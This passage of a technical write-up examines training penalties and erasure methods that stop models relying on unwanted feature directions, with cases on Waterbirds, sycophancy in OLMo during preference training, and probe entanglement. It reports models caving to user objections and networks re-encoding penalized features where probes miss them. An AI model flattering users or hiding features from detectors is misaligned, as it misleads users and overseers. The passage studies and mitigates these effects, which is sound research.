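- **Gradient times input:** ν = ⟨∇s(z), v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩, the same rate multiplied by the activation's own coordinate along v.
- **Shuffle:** ν = s(z_swap) − s(z), the change in the output when the coordinate along v comes from another example, z′.

In the shuffle version, z_swap = z + (⟨z′, v⟩ − ⟨z, v⟩)v. This is an interchange intervention along one direction, and training pushes its effect toward zero.

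With a linear readout, s(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + a, the three versions are almost the same. The gradient of s is w for every input, so ν equals

- ⟨w, v⟩ for the gradient version
- ⟨w, v⟩ · ⟨z, v⟩ for gradient times input
- ⟨w, v⟩ · (⟨z′, v⟩ − ⟨z, v⟩) for shuffle

Squaring and averaging gives ⟨w, v⟩² times a constant. The constant is 1 for the first version, the average of ⟨z, v⟩² for the second, and twice the variance of ⟨z, v⟩ for the third. If the activations vary along v, all three constants are positive, so each penalty is zero only if w is orthogonal to v.

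Suppose a readout orthogonal to v achieves the lowest possible task loss. Its penalty is zero, so no readout can have a lower total loss, and any readout that ties with it must also have the lowest task loss and zero penalty. Even a very small λ is therefore enough to select a readout that ignores v.

The two-coordinate model of Waterbirds doesn't meet this condition, because under perfect confounding the sum readout has the lowest task loss. The task loss and the penalty therefore pull in different directions. With squared error, v = e2 and the gradient penalty, the best weights satisfy

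w2 / w1 = 0.25 / (0.25 + λ)

| λ | Weight on b relative to c | Accuracy where they agree | Accuracy where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 81.4% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 97.4% |

Every row uses the same training data, which contain no conflict examples, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing v. If the directions for bird and background overlapped, a strong penalty would also reduce accuracy.

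### Waterbirds with a trainable network

Fel and colleagues tested the penalties on their perfectly confounded version of Waterbirds, this time training all of DINOv2 along with a three-layer readout. They re-estimated the background direction every 100 steps. Models trained with the penalties reached between 93% and 97.7% worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs, compared with 51.6% for ordinary training.

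The training labels fit the bird and the background equally well, so the information needed to choose between them must have come from the 64 pairs of images that supplied the background direction. Half of these 128 images are conflict examples. Fel and colleagues needed images of each bird on both backgrounds and had to know which background was which, but they didn't need to know which birds were waterbirds. If they had labelled the birds too, they could have used the same images for deep feature reweighting. The penalty therefore avoids the need to label 64 birds, but it still depends on images that break the correlation.

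With DINOv2 frozen, the erasure methods INLP, LEACE and a simple projection had about the same worst-group accuracy as the penalties. The background remained easy to detect in the activations after training with a penalty, but not after erasure. When the whole network was trainable and the intervention was at block 9, a middle layer, the penalties outperformed the erasure methods, with worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%.

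A penalty can also change which part of an image a model relies on. Fel and colleagues used latents from a sparse autoencoder as directions to train one chainsaw classifier to rely on the saw and another to rely on the wood. Covering the saw lowered the first classifier's chainsaw score by about 63% but hardly changed the second's, which fell by about 75% when the wood was covered.

They also applied the penalty only when a chosen latent was active, so that it depended on what was in the picture. One golf-ball classifier had to rely on the tee if there was one and otherwise on the ball. In pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered its score by about 27%, compared with 7% for covering the ball. These tests used a frozen network and a few classes.

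### When the feature moves

A penalty on a fixed direction constrains only that direction. When Fel and colleagues penalized the original background direction throughout training, worst-group accuracy rose, but the network gradually encoded the background along another direction.

They explain this with a small linear network. An encoder turns the input features into an activation, a projection P removes the direction v, and a linear readout with weights w produces the output. Let b be the unwanted feature and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for squared error is the prediction minus the target. Each training step changes the encoder's direction for b by an amount proportional to

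−(Pw) · average of δ·b

If b would help predict the label, the errors correlate with b as soon as the projection removes it, and a new encoding of b starts to grow along Pw, the direction that the readout already uses for the intended feature. In the two-coordinate model, removing e2 leaves a readout that uses e1, so the model begins to encode the background in e1, the bird's coordinate. An intervention meant to separate the two features can therefore cause the model to encode them along the same direction.

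Re-estimating the direction should let the intervention follow the feature, but if the new direction overlaps with the intended feature, removing it damages that feature too. In a small simulated network, accuracy fell close to chance when Fel and colleagues recalculated the projection every 20, 50 or 100 steps. When they recalculated it only at the end of training, the two features had moved apart again, and the new projection did much less damage.

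On Waterbirds, re-estimating the direction every 50 steps with the gradient-times-input penalty raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to about 95%. With re-estimation only every 5,000 steps, the network's reliance on the background returned between updates. A penalty doesn't delete the direction, which may be why frequent updates did less harm here than in the simulation. The right interval depends on how fast the network can re-encode the feature, and so partly on the learning rate.

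The form of the penalty also affects what the network encodes. Within each class of bird, the average activations for land and water backgrounds stayed apart under the gradient penalty but merged under gradient times input with regular updates. The latter penalty contains the factor ⟨z, v⟩, so the network can reduce it by no longer encoding the background, even if the readout would still respond to the background. More generally, training against a direction can make detectors of the feature less reliable, so they need retesting afterwards.

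LEACE failed differently. When Fel and colleagues applied it at block 9 of the trainable network, a new linear probe could barely detect the background (AUROC 0.59), but a nonlinear probe still detected it with an AUROC above 0.98. LEACE equalizes only the average activations for land and water, and the activations still varied around those averages in different directions. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, so the readout could use it too. Testing only the erased layer with a linear probe would have missed the remaining background information.

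### Sycophancy in OLMo

Preference training poses a harder problem because the unwanted feature may not be visible in any single example. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Blank and colleagues found in 2026 that OLMo 3, an open language model, became much more sycophantic during DPO. They measured sycophancy by how often the model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question after the user objected.

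Most of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller one. Fel and colleagues had a language model check the data, and it judged fewer than 1% of the answers sycophantic, with more of those being rejected answers than preferred ones. But the large Qwen model is over ten times as sycophantic as the small one. One hypothesis is that OLMo learned the general difference between the two models, including a tendency towards sycophancy that hardly appears in the answers.

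If so, filtering the data should have little effect. Fel and colleagues removed the 30,000 pairs that most strongly activated their sycophancy direction, and sycophancy fell only slightly. Lowering the reward for sycophantic answers and changing the training prompts worked no better than lowering the learning rate, since each reduced sycophancy only by losing some of the benefits of preference training.

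For the penalty, they used the model's preference for the better answer over the worse one as the output s. In one run on the 7-billion-parameter model, they estimated the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly. The model then gave in to the user in 2,217 of them and kept its answer in the rest. They applied the gradient-times-input penalty after layer 17 of 32 and re-estimated the direction every ten steps.

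Sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the average score on six benchmarks was close to that of ordinary DPO. Models with 13 and 32 billion parameters gave similar results. The shuffle penalty did not work, even though it has the same solutions as the gradient-times-input penalty when the readout is linear. The proof of this equivalence is therefore a poor guide to which penalty will work on a language model.

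Fel and colleagues also copied layers from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model. Five layers ending at or just after the penalized layer accounted for about 75% of the reduction in sycophancy, while single layers after the penalized layer contributed nothing. The penalty seems to have worked mainly by changing the activations that reach the readout, with little change to the readout itself.

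The two features were also easy to separate in this model because their directions were nearly perpendicular. The cosine between the sycophancy direction and the average difference between preferred and rejected answers stayed below 0.1. Penalizing a feature such as length might do more damage if its direction overlaps more with that of a good answer. The sycophancy measure is also limited because it counts every changed answer, including those where the user was right to object.

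Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw misalignment return after a second pass, which is independent evidence that a penalized feature can move. Their finding doesn't test the penalty itself, and researchers outside the company need to replicate the OLMo result in particular.

### The angle between two probes

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, asks whether the angle between two features can predict when a model will rely on the wrong one. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with one of three correlated features:

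- **Capitalization:** negative film reviews are in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- **Speaker prefix:** positive reviews begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- **Word overlap:** in MNLI, the second sentence shares many words with the first when the first implies it.

At each layer, Singh fitted one linear probe for the label and another for the correlated feature. Singh measured entanglement as the absolute cosine between the probes' weight vectors, |cos(w_label, w_feature)|, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are parallel. Singh then trained with a penalty that discouraged the two vectors from aligning in the last layer. Like the reliance penalty, it needed extra data, because Singh refitted the probes every ten steps on a balanced set of examples.

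The table shows accuracy on test data without the correlation, after training on data in which 99% of examples had it.

| Correlated feature | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalization | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | +10.0 |
| Capitalization | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | +10.0 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | +10.0 |
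| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | −0.2 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | −0.2 |

All four successes are gains of exactly 10.0 points, and both failures are losses of exactly 0.2, which is very odd across two models and different tasks. An accuracy of 80% on 2,000 test examples has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the measured gains should differ even if the true gains were identical. Every figure in the table also comes from a single random seed, and Singh shows further seeds only for other experiments. Until someone reproduces these gains, they are weak evidence that the penalty works.

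Singh also tested Just Train Twice, which gave little improvement and sometimes did worse than ordinary training. With capitalization, the first Llama model misclassified only 7 of 10,000 training examples, so there were almost no mistakes to give extra weight when training the second model.

Probes could detect the speaker prefix almost perfectly, but at the end of ordinary training its probe was nearly perpendicular to the label's probe, with cosines below 0.01. Singh concludes that a feature does harm when it aligns with the label, and that being easy to detect is not enough. The prefix did less harm than capitalization, but Llama's accuracy was still 30 points lower without the prefix than with it in one experiment, and 14 points lower in the comparison above. Word overlap, which Singh counts as harmful, lowered Llama's accuracy by about 15 points in both.

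Measuring the angle between probes also has a problem, because a probe estimates a feature's filter, not its pattern. Suppose the directions for bird and background in the two-coordinate model are 60 degrees apart, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.93. On balanced data, least-squares probes for the two features are perpendicular, so Singh's measure would be zero even though the features are geometrically entangled.
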